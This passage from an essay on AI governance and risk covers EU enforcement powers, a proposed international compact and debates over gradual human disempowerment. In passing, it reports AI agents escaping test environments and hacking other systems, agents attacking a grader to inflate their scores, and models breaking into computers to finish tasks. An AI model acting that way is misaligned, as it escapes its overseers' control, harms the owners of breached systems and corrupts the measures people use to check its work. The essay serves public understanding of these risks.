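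The European Union has the strongest formal powers over the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Because the rules cover foreign developers who sell in Europe, they come fairly close to the common minimum needed in the race model.

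Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption prevents the Commission from regulating such testing. If they are right, Europe can set minimum standards for products on sale but not for the stronger models still in testing, where much of the race takes place.

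The United States has relied more on requests. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026) concerns weaknesses that the two companies' models had found in methods for protecting data. The National Security Agency reportedly wanted to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, on 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing such research with an old argument about bans, that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

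Only an international agreement could fully address it. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed one on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. His "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, and Britain plans to pursue it while chairing the G20 in 2027. The United States and China have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Neither measure comes close to limiting the speed of AI development, and American chip controls still slow a rival country more than any agreement slows development worldwide.

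The older texts were right that rivalry between states would make a general slowdown hard, but they gave too little attention to what one state can do to companies it can regulate. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, stop AI from fully taking over AI research, and limit the pace of progress. Such a law would avoid the antitrust problem because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other.

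### A gradual loss of influence

Christiano worries that people could lose control even if nobody wins an AI race and every company is kept within the law, because each decision to delegate something to AI makes sense for whoever makes it. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people handing their work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them if they tried to take it back.

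The Hugging Face incident included a small version of the first half of Christiano's 2019 story. The agents' success at a task was measured by a grader's score, so they attacked the grader. Cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios often works the same way. People noticed the cheating in both cases, but Christiano was worried about goals such as security or prosperity, where official figures could keep improving for years while actual conditions got worse.

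Critics have asked why this should happen on a large scale. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* accepts that machine learning is better at easily measured goals, but doubts that the resulting failure is likely enough to worry about. In a comment on *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020), Donald Hobson objected to the gradual part of the scenario. An AI told to reduce crime might begin with education programmes and less lead pollution, he argued, but no sharp line separates these from rewiring people's brains. On this view, a powerful enough system would soon move on from harmless methods, and the catastrophe would be sudden.

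The best-known current version is *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the fighting, the government would have less reason to, much as some oil-rich governments can ignore their citizens. People who lost influence in one area would then lose it in others, for example when companies used their wealth to change the law. Christiano's story starts from AI that doesn't do what its users intend, but Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if each system mostly obeyed its owner.

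Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, was sceptical of that last step. If AI systems really served their users, and it took little to make them do so, people could ask them what was going wrong and how to prevent it. But good advice doesn't remove a conflict of interest. In the race model, both teams know they would be better off if both were careful, and they cut their precautions anyway. Greenblatt's objection is stronger where people can make binding agreements or pass laws, and good advisers should make both easier.

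Hanson's more hopeful expectation has held so far in one sense, because courts, contracts and property still work. The leading developers sue one another, rent from one another and sell to one another's customers. But Hanson was optimistic because he expected machines to have their own stake in the law. Today's models own nothing and sign no contracts, and some have broken into other people's computers when it helped them finish a task. The law instead restrains their owners, through liability and fines.

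Neither Hanson's reason nor the larger claim about disempowerment can be tested yet, because people still do most jobs, pay most taxes and hold every public office. They can also still switch AI systems off, as OpenAI did when it paused its training runs.
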